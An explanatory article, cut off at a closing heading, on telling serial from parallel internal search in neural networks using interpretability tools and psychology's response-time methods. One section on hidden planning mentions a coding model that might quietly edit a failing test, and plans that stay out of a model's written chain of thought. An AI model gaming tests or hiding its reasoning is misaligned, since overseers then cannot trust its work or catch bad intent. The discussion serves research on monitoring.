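# Telling parallel internal search from serial reasoning in neural networks with methods from cognitive science

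## What would it mean for a network to weigh alternatives in parallel?

A system choosing among several options can examine them one at a time, which psychologists call serial processing, or all together, which they call parallel processing. Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments to find out which kind of processing people use when they search a picture for a shape or their memory for a word. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks. A chess network picks one move from perhaps thirty legal ones, and a language model picks one rhyme word or one answer. Either may have compared several candidates internally before choosing, but the choice alone does not show whether it did.

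An alternative, or candidate, is any option the system could choose. In internal search, a network evaluates two or more alternatives by their consequences and chooses on that basis. This all happens within its activations, the numbers its units pass to one another as it runs.

### How a transformer computes

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because every layer of the network reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the update at layer ℓ like this:

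h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream after that layer's attention has added its output. Attention consists of several heads that move information between positions. The heads run in parallel, and the layer sums their outputs. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then applies the same transformation to each position separately, with many neurons active at once.

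Each layer needs the output of the one below it, so the layers run in order. After the last layer, the network turns the residual stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run from bottom to top is called a forward pass. To write text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again.

A transformer performs many operations at once within a layer, but it runs its layers in order and generates its tokens in order. It is both parallel and serial whatever it is computing, so it isn't useful to ask which of the two a transformer is.

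The useful question is whether a network's algorithm weighs alternatives in parallel. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. In an example from He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a cash register's problem is addition, its algorithm may be to add the rightmost digits and carry, and its parts may be cogs or silicon. Someone who knows that the parts are silicon still doesn't know how the machine carries. *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also places the choice between serial and parallel processing at the level of the algorithm.

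Arithmetic gives a clear case of a serial algorithm running inside one forward pass. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The researchers ranked numbers at each layer by how strongly they showed up in the activations. The number 21 ranked first at around 71 percent of the network's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The model wrote only 49. But all three numbers had risen in the ranking together before they separated, so an answer can begin to show up in the activations before the steps leading to it are complete.

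The steps of that sum had to run in order, because 21 has to be found before it can be doubled. Two candidate moves in chess do not depend on each other in this way, so a network could evaluate them in either order or at the same time, and only measurement can show which it does.

Zhang, Liu and Townsend (2018), in *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Critical Statistics*, give the definitions that psychologists use for this. In a serial model the processes run end to end, so each one begins when the previous one stops. In a parallel model all of them begin at the same moment, though they may stop at different moments. For a network, depth can take the place of time: either the evaluations of two alternatives overlap in the layers they occupy, or one begins only in layers above those where the other ended. (A model can also put off one evaluation to a later token, which is serial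 processing on a larger scale.)

Under these definitions, both serial and parallel models can finish evaluating either of two candidates first. So if a network finishes evaluating one move by layer 15 and the other by layer 20, it could be working serially or in parallel. To tell which, we need to know the layer where the later evaluation started, which is much harder to observe.

### Representing, evaluating and selecting

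Researchers who study human choice divide it into steps. *Decision-making and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, a review that draws on neuroeconomics, lists representing the problem, valuing the possible actions and selecting one by its value, followed by two steps of learning from the outcome. *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* describes a shorter model with only valuation and selection. Similarly, a network represents an alternative if its activations carry information about that option. It evaluates the alternative if it computes something about what would happen if it chose that option and how good that would be. It selects when these evaluations determine the output.

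Representing alternatives is only part of weighing them, though people easily mistake it for the whole process. Suppose a language model gives "rabbit" a probability of 60 percent as the next word and "habit" 30 percent. The percentages might come from a comparison of how the two lines would read, or they might just reflect how often each word followed similar lines in the training text. In the Claude paper, the model had to silently count the characters in a 40-character line, and the activations favoured "forty", with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty" close by. This spread presumably reflected uncertainty about the count, and the model was very unlikely to be working out what would happen if the line had 43 characters.

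*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger case, an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model. The model had to continue a rhyming couplet about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, its activations represented both "rabbit" and "habit". Without intervention, it ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it ended the line with "a powerful habit".

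This is much more than a spread of probabilities, because the planned word had an effect. Nainani and colleagues define planning by this kind of effect. Suppressing the early representation of a future word must change the next token, change something in between, and make the word itself disappear. Still, a model could pass this test without internal search. The experiment shows that "habit" was available as a substitute, but not that the model had worked out what a line ending in "habit" would be like and judged it worse than one ending in the planned word.

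A network's activations can also show which alternative it selected without showing whether it compared them. In another test from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the prompt told the model that its last choice had made it happy or sad, and that it should consider repeating the choice or switching. Both strategies appeared in the prompt, but only the one that fitted the reported mood was strong in the activations, and swapping it for the other there flipped the answer. It is unknown whether the model ever assessed the other strategy.

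### One chess move, four accounts

Take a chess position in which White is considering two moves. The queen can capture a loose pawn, but this takes her away from White's back rank, where a black rook will then give checkmate. Or White can push the pawn in front of the king, which wins nothing but gives the king an escape square. Suppose that a network with 40 layers correctly pushes the pawn after a single forward pass. At least four different things could have happened inside it. (The layer numbers are invented.)

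On the serial account, layers 10 to 17 compute what follows the capture, where the queen takes, the rook comes down and the king has nowhere to go. Layers 18 to 25 then compute what follows the pawn push, after which the rook can do no harm. A later layer compares the two results. The network could also start with the pawn push, and it could skip the capture if the push was rated good enough. Whether it does so depends on what psychologists call the stopping rule, which determines whether a system responds once one process has finished or waits for all of them.

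If the network evaluates the moves in parallel, both evaluations start at layer 10, in different heads and neurons or at different positions. The network may finish evaluating the capture by layer 14, since the mate is short, and the pawn push by layer 20. As in the serial case, it then compares the two separate results.

*The perceptual processing of fused multi-spectral imagery* (Fox and Houpt, 2016), a study of how people use pictures from two cameras, defines coactive processing as the pooling of information from several sources. In the chess case, one stream of evidence would concern the capture and another the pawn push, and both would feed a single running total. The pawn to be won moves the total a little towards capturing. The exposed back rank moves it a long way towards the pawn push, and the new escape square moves it further in that direction. The total alone decides the move,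 and no layer holds a separate result for either candidate. A transformer could easily pool evidence this way, since each of its layers adds to a shared vector.

Finally, the network may not compare moves at all. Its training may have included thousands of positions with a boxed-in king and a queen tied to the back rank, and in most of them pushing the pawn was right. The network would then have learned to respond to that pattern without working out what the black rook would do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that a simple learned rule is enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, whereas a trained network that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a search through possible continuations. Researchers have since looked inside chess networks to test this.

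All four networks push the pawn, and they might assign that move the same probability. To tell them apart, a researcher would first have to find out whether the activations contain a separate assessment of each move's consequences. If they do not, the network is pooling evidence or following a learned response. If they do, the researcher would still have to find out whether the two assessments overlapped in time. A network could also combine these processes, with a learned response cutting thirty legal moves down to two and a real comparison then choosing between them.

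### Three tools for looking inside

A researcher who studies a network can record every activation, change some of them and run the same case again, which psychologists cannot do with people. Three methods are very common.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from another network's activations, such as whether the queen's capture loses the game. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues also warn that a powerful enough probe may compute the answer itself. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

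The logit lens applies the network's output layer directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. This shows which answer the network would rank highest if it stopped there, but not whether later layers use that answer. In early layers it often produces gibberish, because the activations are not yet in the right format for the output layer. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 in the arithmetic test came from a refined version, the Jacobian lens, which corrects for the difference in format by estimating how activations at each layer affect later output on average. The Jacobian lens only finds concepts that correspond to a single token.

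Activation patching is an intervention in which the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. A change is evidence that those activations causally affect the output, but it doesn't by itself show what they represent. The activations may still matter even if the output doesn't change, since the network could have another way to produce it.

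In the chess example, probes could locate the layer at which each move's outcome becomes readable, and patching could test whether changing that outcome changes the move the network chooses. Neither method would identify the layer where the evaluation starts, because it may begin before a probe can read any part of it.

Failing to find a plan is weak evidence too, because the result depends on the tool used. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reproduced the rhyme-planning result in two small open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Six methods that work on the residual stream missed the planning. Only cross-layer transcoders, which rebuild a network's MLP computations out of simpler parts that people can label, revealed it. Nainani and colleagues, using a different tool, had concluded that Gemma 2 2B wrote the carrot couplet without planning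 and settled on its rhyme at the last moment. The two studies used different criteria, so their results may be compatible.

### Why it matters for hidden planning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, the chain of thought, partly to catch bad intentions. A plan that a model considers and rejects inside a forward pass never appears in the text. For example, a coding model that has to make a failing test pass can repair the program or quietly edit the test. If it repairs the program, the output looks the same whether or not it first considered cheating, which a developer would want to know. One reason Nainani and colleagues give for their work is that hidden planning could let a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning. In safety tests on Claude, the Jacobian lens picked up words such as "leverage" and "manipulation"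 where the output made no such thing explicit. This hints that the ingredients for hidden planning exist, but a word in the activations does not show that the model compared plans.

Whether a network evaluates plans serially or in parallel affects how many it could compare without writing any of them down. If each evaluation takes eight layers and thirty layers are available, a serial network can fit in three plans. It has to evaluate a fourth during later tokens, where some of the work may end up in writing. A parallel network uses more heads and neurons for extra plans but no more layers, so it might compare a dozen plans in the same eight layers and write down none of them.

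However, Ku and colleagues point out that items with shared features interfere with one another when a system processes them in parallel. As this predicts, models that take images as input easily spot an object that differs from everything around it, but when the target is a combination of features, such as a particular colour and shape, they get worse as more objects are added. They also attach the colour of one object to the shape of another, as people do under time pressure. These experiments used objects in pictures, and plans may not work the same way. If they do, a network would have the most trouble comparing plans that share most of their steps, and would benefit most from considering those one at a time.

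## Why don't longer search times prove serial processing?

Psychologists can only time a person's whole response, not the mental comparisons within it, and see how that time changes when there is more to compare. *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) reported an experiment of this kind. Eight students each saw series of one to six digits, one digit at a time. After each series, there was a two-second delay and a warning signal, and then a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. The students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 percent of trials, so their responses differed mainly in speed.

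Each extra digit in memory added 37.9 milliseconds to the average response time, and a straight line accounted for 99.4 percent of the variation in the averages. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind for a long run of trials, and each extra digit added 38.3 milliseconds. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another. If so, they compare 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as they can silently name digits.

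The same data also seemed to show when the search stops. A self-terminating search ends as soon as it finds a match, while an exhaustive search always goes through the whole list. With s digits in memory, a self-terminating serial search makes s comparisons when the test digit is absent, but only (s + 1)/2 on average when it is present. "Yes" times should therefore rise with list length half as steeply as "no" times. They rose about equally steeply, so Sternberg inferred that people went on comparing after they had found the match. He pointed out that if checking for a match is slow, doing so after every comparison could take longer than finishing the list.

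Treisman and Gelade's feature-integration theory of attention (1980) relied on a similar measurement in vision. In a standard visual search experiment, an observer reports as fast as possible whether a display contains a target, and the experimenter varies the number of other items, called distractors. Some targets "pop out", which means that extra distractors do not slow the search. Treisman, Sykes and Gelade found this in 1977 when they had people look for a pink target among brown and purple distractors. Other searches are hard, such as finding a T on its side among mirror-image Ts. In hard searches, each extra item usually adds 20 to 50 milliseconds, according to *Parallel and Serial Processes in Visual Search* (Thornton and Gilden, 2007). According to feature-integration theory, people register simple features such as colour across the whole display at once, but they need attention to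 combine a colour with a shape, and they can attend to only one object at a time.

Many psychologists concluded from this work that people process items in parallel if response times stay flat as items are added, and one by one if the times rise in a straight line.

### Slower does not mean one at a time

Longer search times don't prove serial processing because a parallel system can also slow down when it has more to do. One hose fills six buckets in the same total time whether it fills them one after another or all at once through a six-way splitter. Psychologists use the term capacity to describe how the speed of each process changes when more processes must run. A system has unlimited capacity if each item takes as long to process with others as it does alone, and limited capacity if each item takes longer with others.

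Sternberg knew that a straight line alone was not conclusive. He calculated the largest increase that parallel comparisons could produce if their times were independent, and his students' times rose faster than that. But Townsend (1990) points out in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that this calculation ruled out none of the limited-capacity parallel models, and that few people noticed this at the time.

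Basic probability theory shows how well such a model can do. Suppose that each comparison takes a random time from an exponential distribution with mean m. A comparison that is still running then has the same chance of finishing in the next millisecond no matter how long it has already taken. Its rate of finishing is 1/m.

A serial exhaustive search of n items runs n comparisons end to end, so it takes n·m on average.

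In an unlimited-capacity parallel search, all n comparisons start together, and each finishes at a constant rate of 1/m. Their combined rate is n/m, so the first finishes after m/n on average. The remaining comparisons still have the same expected time left as when they started, so the next finish takes another m/(n − 1) on average, and so on, up to m for the last one. The whole search therefore takes m(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) on average.

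Now suppose that all n comparisons start together but share a fixed total rate of 1/m. Each runs at a rate of 1/(n·m), and the first finishes after an average time of m. The remaining n − 1 comparisons take over the freed capacity, so their combined rate is still 1/m and the next one finishes after another m on average. Finishing all n therefore takes n·m on average, the same as in the serial search.

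With m set to 38 milliseconds, close to Sternberg's slope, the average comparison times in milliseconds are:

| Items in memory | Serial | Parallel, unlimited capacity | Parallel, fixed total rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 57 | 76 |
| 4 | 152 | 79 | 152 |
| 6 | 228 | 93 | 228 |

The unlimited-capacity model also predicts longer search times with more items, although the individual comparisons don't slow down. The search ends only when the slowest comparison finishes, and with more comparisons the slowest one tends to take longer. But the predicted times rise along a curve, and Sternberg could reject a curve of roughly this shape. He could not have rejected the fixed-rate model this way, because it predicts the same straight line as his own serial model.

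### The two-item case

The agreement goes far beyond averages. Take two items, A and B, and a serial system that starts with either one equally often. The probability density for A finishing after time t, and B after a further time u, is:

1/2 · (1/m)e^(−t/m) · (1/m)e^(−u/m)

In the fixed-rate parallel system, A and B each begin at rate 1/(2m). For the same outcome, A must finish at t, B must still be running at t, and B must then take a further u at the full rate:

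(1/(2m))e^(−t/(2m)) · e^(−t/(2m)) · (1/m)e^(−u/m)

The two middle exponentials multiply to e^(−t/m), so the expressions are identical and, by symmetry, are also identical when B finishes first. The two systems therefore share the distribution of total times, the proportion of trials on which A finishes first, and every relation between the order and the times. A researcher who recorded exactly when each item finished, over a million trials, still could not tell the systems apart.

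The parallel system starts work on B earlier than the serial system does. But the time an exponential process has left follows the same distribution however long it has already run, so this early work can't be detected from the finishing times. The same problem arises when we try to tell parallel from serial evaluation in a chess network by the layers at which it finishes evaluating two moves.

Psychologists call it mimicry when a serial and a parallel model make the same predictions for the data at hand. *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes* (Townsend, 1971) gave early results for exponential models like these. By 1977, Townsend and Dirk Vorberg had proved equivalences for much wider classes of models.

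### Which models have a twin?

The two-item argument also works when the items are processed at different speeds. Suppose a parallel system processes A at rate a and B at rate b until one finishes. If A finishes first, B continues at a new rate b′, and if B finishes first, A continues at a new rate a′.

A serial system can always copy this. It starts with A with probability a/(a + b) and otherwise with B. It processes the first item at rate a + b, then the remaining item at rate b′ if that is B or a′ if it is A. Suppose that in the parallel system, while both items are running, A takes 20 milliseconds on average and B takes 60. The serial system then starts with A on three trials out of four, and its first item takes 15 milliseconds on average whether it is A or B. This is an odd design, because at the start the two items differ only in how often they go first, but its finishing times and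 orders match the parallel system's exactly.

A parallel model cannot always copy a serial one. For example, a serial system might start with item A or item B equally often, and finish that first item in 20 milliseconds on average when it is A and 60 when it is B. No parallel system with exponential finishing times can do this. When both items are processed together at rates a and b, the average time until one finishes depends on the combined rate a + b, and it is the same whichever item finishes first. Serial models in which the speed of the first step depends on the item therefore have no equivalent in this class of parallel models. With two items, the serial models have five adjustable parameters (one probability and four rates) and the parallel models have four.

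For this class, then, finishing times could rule out every parallel model and still fit a serial one, but never the reverse. Townsend warns that parallel models are a special case of serial ones only in their mathematical descriptions, which does not mean that a parallel machine made of gears or neurons works like a serial one.

The advantage also tends to reverse when researchers measure accuracy instead of speed. If processing is cut short, a parallel system can leave several items partly processed, whereas a strictly serial system leaves at most one. Townsend suggested looking for this difference in people's mistakes. Someone who has partly processed several letters should confuse more than one of them with similar letters on the same trial, and do so more often than chance predicts.

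### The rule that outlived its refutation

Psychologists still took a straight-line increase in search time with the number of items as evidence of serial processing. Townsend complained in 1990 that they made this inference almost automatically. Some researchers defended serial processing as the simpler explanation, but Townsend doubted that it was. With practice, search time that rose steeply with the number of items can become nearly flat, and he thought it simpler to suppose that a parallel system had gained capacity than that a serial system had become parallel. He also objected to calling processing serial by convention, because people soon forget that the label is a convention.

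Baylor University's online exercise *Lab 4. Searching Short-Term Memory* still gives the old interpretation, presenting the straight line as Sternberg's discovery that people search memory serially. It is also tempting to infer serial processing when a language model writes more tokens for a picture with more objects in it.

Sternberg's conclusion may nevertheless be right. According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, he reviewed fifty years of evidence in 2016 and still judged serial exhaustive search the best explanation. He argues that some critics relied on experiments whose procedures differed from his in important ways. Townsend and Fifić are less confident in *Parallel versus serial processing and individual differences in high-speed search* (2004). They accept that experiments have ruled out some serial and some parallel models, but say that telling the remaining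 reasonable models apart has proved extremely difficult.

Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". This is partly because researchers have often confused the serial-parallel distinction with a system's capacity, its stopping rule and whether its processes influence one another. A change in any of these can make search time rise more steeply with the number of items.

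### What mimicry leaves intact

Flat response times are still strong evidence for parallel processing. A serial system would take no longer over eight items than over two only if it happened to handle each item four times as fast. Adding distractors doesn't slow a parallel system that has unlimited capacity and responds as soon as it recognises the target. Townsend thought researchers had paid too little attention to how much more flat response times reveal about architecture than rising ones, which mostly indicate that capacity is limited somewhere.

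Experiments can also limit viewing time instead of only varying the number of items. Suppose an observer sees five items together for 200 milliseconds in one condition, and each item alone for 200 milliseconds in another. A serial system has only about 40 milliseconds per item when they appear together, so its accuracy should drop. A parallel system has the full 200 milliseconds per item in both conditions. Eriksen and Spencer in 1969, and Shiffrin and Gardner in 1972, used this method, and their results supported parallel processing. Townsend and his colleagues reversed it by showing each item alone for only 40 milliseconds. A serial system should then do equally well in both conditions, while a parallel system should do worse when the items appear one at a time. The results again favoured parallel processing. Both versions assume that presenting items in sequence does not disturb a serial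 system, and a few models can still mimic each other in these experiments.

Another design, the parallel-serial tester, grew out of a 1972 experiment by Snodgrass. A person sees two patterns, each of which is either A or B. In three separate tasks, the person says which position holds the only A, whether both patterns are A, or whether at least one is A. Assuming people respond as soon as they know the answer, certain sums of average response times must be equal if processing is serial, but not if it is parallel.

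For example, suppose A takes 20 milliseconds on average and B takes 60, and consider only trials where finishing one pattern settles the answer. These are AB and BA in the "which position" task, BB when the question is whether both are A, and AA when the question is whether either is A. A serial system that starts on either side equally often averages 40 milliseconds on AB and 40 on BA, for a total of 80. It averages 60 on BB and 20 on AA, which also total 80. An unlimited-capacity parallel system with exponentially distributed processing times averages 15 on each mixed pair, for a total of 30, but 30 on BB and 10 on AA, for a total of 40.

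The serial twin from the previous pages cannot escape this test. To match the parallel times, it would have to spend 15 milliseconds on an opening A when the other pattern was a B, but 10 when the other pattern was another A, before it had looked at the other pattern at all. (The factorial tests that psychologists developed later exploit a similar weakness.)

In experiments by Snodgrass and Townsend, culminating in a 1980 study, people appeared to process complex patterns serially, but there were signs that they could process simple ones in parallel. One possible objection is that people may not process the patterns the same way in all three tasks.

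### Searching for more than one target

Thornton and Gilden applied a different design, which A. H. C. van der Heijden had introduced in 1975, to visual search on a large scale. The observer still reports whether a display contains any target, but some displays contain several targets, and in some every item is a target. On these pure-target displays, a serial search always finds a target at the first item it examines, so extra targets should not change its speed. In most parallel models, extra targets speed up the response, because the observer can respond as soon as the fastest process finishes. If processing times are exponential with mean m and capacity is unlimited, the average search time falls from m with one target to m/4 with four.

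A speed-up with more targets is therefore strong evidence against serial search. A serial search that favours a particular location could also produce one, because more targets make it more likely that one is there. Thornton and Gilden checked their data for this and found no sign of it.

A lack of speed-up is harder to interpret. In the fixed-rate parallel model, the earliest finish takes m on average regardless of the number of items, so pure-target times are also flat. This result assumes that finishing times are exponentially distributed. If evidence about each item has to build up gradually, splitting a fixed capacity delays even the earliest finish, and pure-target times should rise with the number of items. But a parallel system with somewhat more capacity could still produce flat times.

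The displays held one, two or four items in a circle around the point where observers fixed their eyes. Small displays kept the items in clear view and discouraged eye movements, which would have made the search serial for reasons unrelated to attention. In the motion experiments, observers looked for targets that moved across the screen, moved towards or away from them, or rotated, in each case in a particular direction. Extra targets sped up the search for the first two kinds of motion but not for rotation.

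In the same data, response times on displays with no targets followed the same pattern as on pure-target displays, so observers sometimes rejected four distractors faster than one or two. Neither standard serial nor standard parallel models predict this, because an observer has to check every item to be sure that there is no target. Observers seem to have given up early on larger displays, trading accuracy for speed. In the search for rotation, they missed a single target among three distractors nearly 20 percent of the time.

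The speed-up therefore could not be measured directly from the response times. Thornton and Gilden instead simulated serial and parallel searches that gathered evidence about the items and could make mistakes, and compared them with the response times and errors from 29 search tasks. The tasks ranged from easy colour searches to telling shapes from their mirror images, and most had eight or nine observers. A limited-capacity parallel process fit most of the tasks best, including many that psychologists had presumed to be serial, though a distinct group did fit a serial process. The researchers caution that results from displays of at most four items may not carry over to more crowded scenes.

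## How does systems factorial technology tell serial from parallel?

Sternberg's 1966 experiment varied the number of digits people had to compare, but a parallel system with limited capacity can slow down with more digits just as a serial system does. In 1969 he proposed the additive-factors method, in which the experimenter keeps the number of processes the same and makes each one easier or harder.

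Suppose a person carries out process A and then process B. One change to the task slows only A, by 40 milliseconds, and another slows only B, by 30. Together, the changes should add 70 milliseconds, because the delays come one after the other. *Small is beautiful*, a defence of experiments with few participants, points out that this reasoning assumes each process begins only after the previous one has finished.

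If the delays did not add up, Sternberg's method implied that either one of the changes had affected both stages or the task did not consist of two separate serial stages. The method did not predict what a parallel system would do. Psychologists worked this out over the following decades, and Townsend and Nozawa (1995), in *Spatio-temporal properties of elementary perception*, turned the results into a set of tests now known as systems factorial technology, or SFT.

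The tests compare how much slowing process B lengthens the response time when process A is slow and when A is fast. In a serial system that completes both processes, the increase is the same either way. In a parallel system that waits for both, slowing B adds less time when A is slow, because much of B's delay passes while the system is still waiting for A. In a parallel system that responds as soon as either process finishes, slowing B adds more time when A is slow, because a fast A usually triggers the response before B's delay matters.

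### Two processes, four conditions

Suppose a person watches a screen where two dots of light can appear. Process A detects the left dot and process B detects the right one, and each process takes longer when its dot is dim than when it is bright. Psychologists label the slow version L (for low salience) and the fast version H (for high), which gives four conditions: LL, LH, HL and HH, with the letter for A first.

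The experimenter also needs trials with only one dot, to measure how fast each process runs alone. Psychologists call the full design double factorial because it varies both the number of targets and their salience, as *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups* explains. The number of salience conditions doubles with each added process, so a study of six processes would need 64.

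The mean interaction contrast, or MIC, compares the average response times in the four conditions:

MIC = (RT_LL − RT_LH) − (RT_HL − RT_HH)

The first bracket is the time a slow B adds when A is slow, and the second is the time it adds when A is fast. The time a person needs to press the button cancels out if it is the same in all four conditions.

An average discards most of what the response times contain. SFT therefore also makes the comparison at every moment, using the survivor function S(t), which is the probability that the person has not yet responded by time t. The survivor interaction contrast, or SIC, is:

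SIC(t) = [S_LL(t) − S_LH(t)] − [S_HL(t) − S_HH(t)]

The area under a survivor function equals the average response time, so the area under the SIC curve, counting any part below zero as negative, equals the MIC. Some papers, including *The Abelian group structure of full factorial designs*, use the probability that the response has already occurred instead of the survivor function, which reverses the signs.

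All of this depends on selective influence, the assumption that each factor changes the speed of only one process. The derivations below also assume that the two processing times vary independently from trial to trial.

### The parallel cases

Let a be the probability that process A is still running at time t when A is slow, and a′ the probability when A is fast. Define b and b′ the same way for process B. A slow process is more likely to be still running at time t, so a ≥ a′ and b ≥ b′.

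Consider the task of pressing a button on seeing either dot. A parallel system that responds to the first detection has not yet responded at time t only if both processes are still running. In the LL condition the probability of this is ab, in LH it is ab′, and so on. Therefore:

SIC(t) = ab − ab′ − a′b + a′b′ = (a − a′)(b − b′)

This is the effect of A's factor multiplied by the effect of B's factor. Neither effect can be negative, so the SIC is never negative, whatever the distribution of processing times. If, at some moment, each process is still running with probability 0.5 when slow and 0.25 when fast, each effect is 0.25 and the SIC is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625.

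Now change the task, so that the person presses the button only if both dots are there. A parallel system has then responded by time t only if both processes have finished, which in the LL condition has probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The survivor function is one minus this, or a + b − ab. When we put the four survivor functions into the contrast, every term with a single letter appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the products are left:

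SIC(t) = −(a − a′)(b − b′)

The curve is the mirror image of the previous one and never rises above zero.

### The serial cases

A serial system can also stop after one detection. Suppose it starts with A with probability p and otherwise with B, and responds when that process finishes. Its survivor function in the LL condition is pa + (1 − p)b. This has no product of a and b because only one process runs on any trial, so all the terms in the contrast cancel and the SIC is zero at every moment. The result requires p to be the same in all four conditions, which would not be true of a system that started more often with the brighter dot.

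If the serial system goes through both processes, its response time is the sum of their durations. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the MIC is zero, as in Sternberg's method. But the SIC curve first goes below zero and then above, which Townsend and his colleagues did not expect before deriving it.

A serial system can meet a very early deadline only if both processes are quick, so speeding up B helps mainly when A is already fast. The second bracket in the SIC is then larger, so the curve is negative. If there is still no response late in the trial, both processes were usually slow. Speeding up B then makes more difference when A is slow, so the curve is positive. The negative and positive areas must be equal in size because they sum to the MIC, which is zero.

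### Pooling the evidence

*Systems Factorial Technology Explained to Humans* (Harding, Goulet and colleagues, 2016) compares a coactive system, which pools its evidence into one total, to two workers who together fasten one wheel with ten nuts. Each would normally fasten five, but if one is slow, the other can do more.

The SIC of such a system is negative for a short time and then positive, with the positive area larger. Early on, a response occurs only if evidence has arrived unusually quickly, which is most likely when both sources are fast, so the curve dips for much the same reason as in the serial case. After that, a second fast source saves less time than the first. If each source delivers one nut a minute, doubling the speed of one raises the combined rate from two to three and cuts the time by a third. Doubling the other as well raises the rate to four and cuts the remaining time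 by only a quarter.

### The five patterns in numbers

To compare the systems, we can assume processing times are exponentially distributed, with a rate of 1 for a slow process and 2 for a fast one. If the unit of time is 120 milliseconds, a slow process takes 120 milliseconds on average and a fast one takes 60.

When two exponential processes race, their rates add. The first finish therefore comes, on average, after 1/2 unit in the LL condition, 1/3 in LH and HL, and 1/4 in HH, so the MIC is 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/12. For the system that waits for both, the earlier and later finishing times always add up to A's time plus B's time. That sum has an MIC of zero, so the MIC for the later finish is −1/12.

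For the coactive system, assume that each source delivers pieces of evidence at rate 1 or 2 and that the system needs two pieces in all. The serial self-terminating system starts with either process equally often. The average times in milliseconds are then:

| System | LL | LH or HL | HH | MIC | SIC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, first to finish | 60 | 40 | 30 | +10 | never negative |
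| Parallel, waits for both | 180 | 140 | 90 | −10 | never positive |
| Serial, self-terminating | 120 | 90 | 60 | 0 | zero throughout |
| Serial, exhaustive | 240 | 180 | 120 | 0 | negative, then positive, with equal areas |
| Coactive | 120 | 80 | 60 | +20 | negative, then a larger positive area |

The exponential distribution and the rates affect the sizes, but not the signs in the two parallel cases or the zeros in the two serial cases.

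The MIC alone cannot distinguish the two serial systems from each other, or the coactive system from the parallel race. With the SIC alone, a researcher may be unsure whether a curve that dips and then rises comes from a serial or a coactive system. Harding and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

The dip that distinguishes a coactive system from a race can be very hard to detect. In the example, it reaches only about −0.009. Harding and colleagues give a statistical test that checks for positive and negative parts of the curve separately. By their formula, a dip this size would be significant at the 5 percent level only with more than 70,000 trials per condition. If the system needed ten pieces of evidence instead of two, the dip would reach about −0.14, and about 300 trials per condition would be enough.

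### Do the twins come apart?

A serial model can mimic a parallel exponential race by processing its first item at the combined rate of A and B. This works in any one condition, but if the experimenter dims the right dot (B), the combined rate falls, and the model must also process the left dot (A) more slowly. Selective influence rules this out because a factor that should affect only B has affected A, so the factorial tests can reject this serial model.

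Parallel systems with limited capacity are no longer a problem either, as long as running the processes together only slows each one down. If A and B both take twice as long together as they would alone, the survivor functions are still products and the SIC keeps its sign.

The fixed-rate system that reproduced Sternberg's straight line is harder to distinguish from a serial one. In a task that requires both processes to finish, it produces exactly the serial exhaustive pattern, because the remaining process speeds up once the other has finished. A's finishing time therefore depends on how hard B is, which violates selective influence. In a task that ends with the first detection, neither process speeds up before the response, so the SIC is positive, as it is for any other race.

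### Measuring capacity

The trials with a single dot make it possible to measure capacity separately. For tasks in which the first detection is enough, Townsend and Nozawa's capacity coefficient is:

C(t) = −log S_AB(t) / [−log S_A(t) − log S_B(t)]

Here S_AB is the survivor function when both dots are present, and S_A and S_B are the survivor functions when only one is. In a race between independent processes that do not slow each other down, S_AB equals S_A multiplied by S_B. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so C(t) equals 1 in this case.

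Suppose that after 300 milliseconds the person has still not responded on 60 percent of trials with only the left dot and on 50 percent of trials with only the right one. With both dots and unlimited capacity, the person should have not yet responded on 30 percent of trials. If the figure is 40 percent, C is about 0.76, and running together has slowed the processes down. If it is only 20 percent, C is about 1.34. Psychologists call this supercapacity, meaning that each process does better with the other running than alone.

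The coefficient does not reveal the architecture. With equally bright dots and exponential times, C is 1/2 for a serial system that stops after one detection and also for the fixed-rate parallel system. Only the SIC separates these two, since it is zero for the first and positive for the second. Coactive systems tend to have a C above 1, because two sources fill the shared total faster than either could, and Harding and colleagues use this as a further check. They advise that if the SIC and the capacity coefficient point to different architectures, one of the assumptions may be wrong. (Tasks that require both processes have their own coefficient, built from the probability of having finished.)

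### Dots of light and remembered syllables

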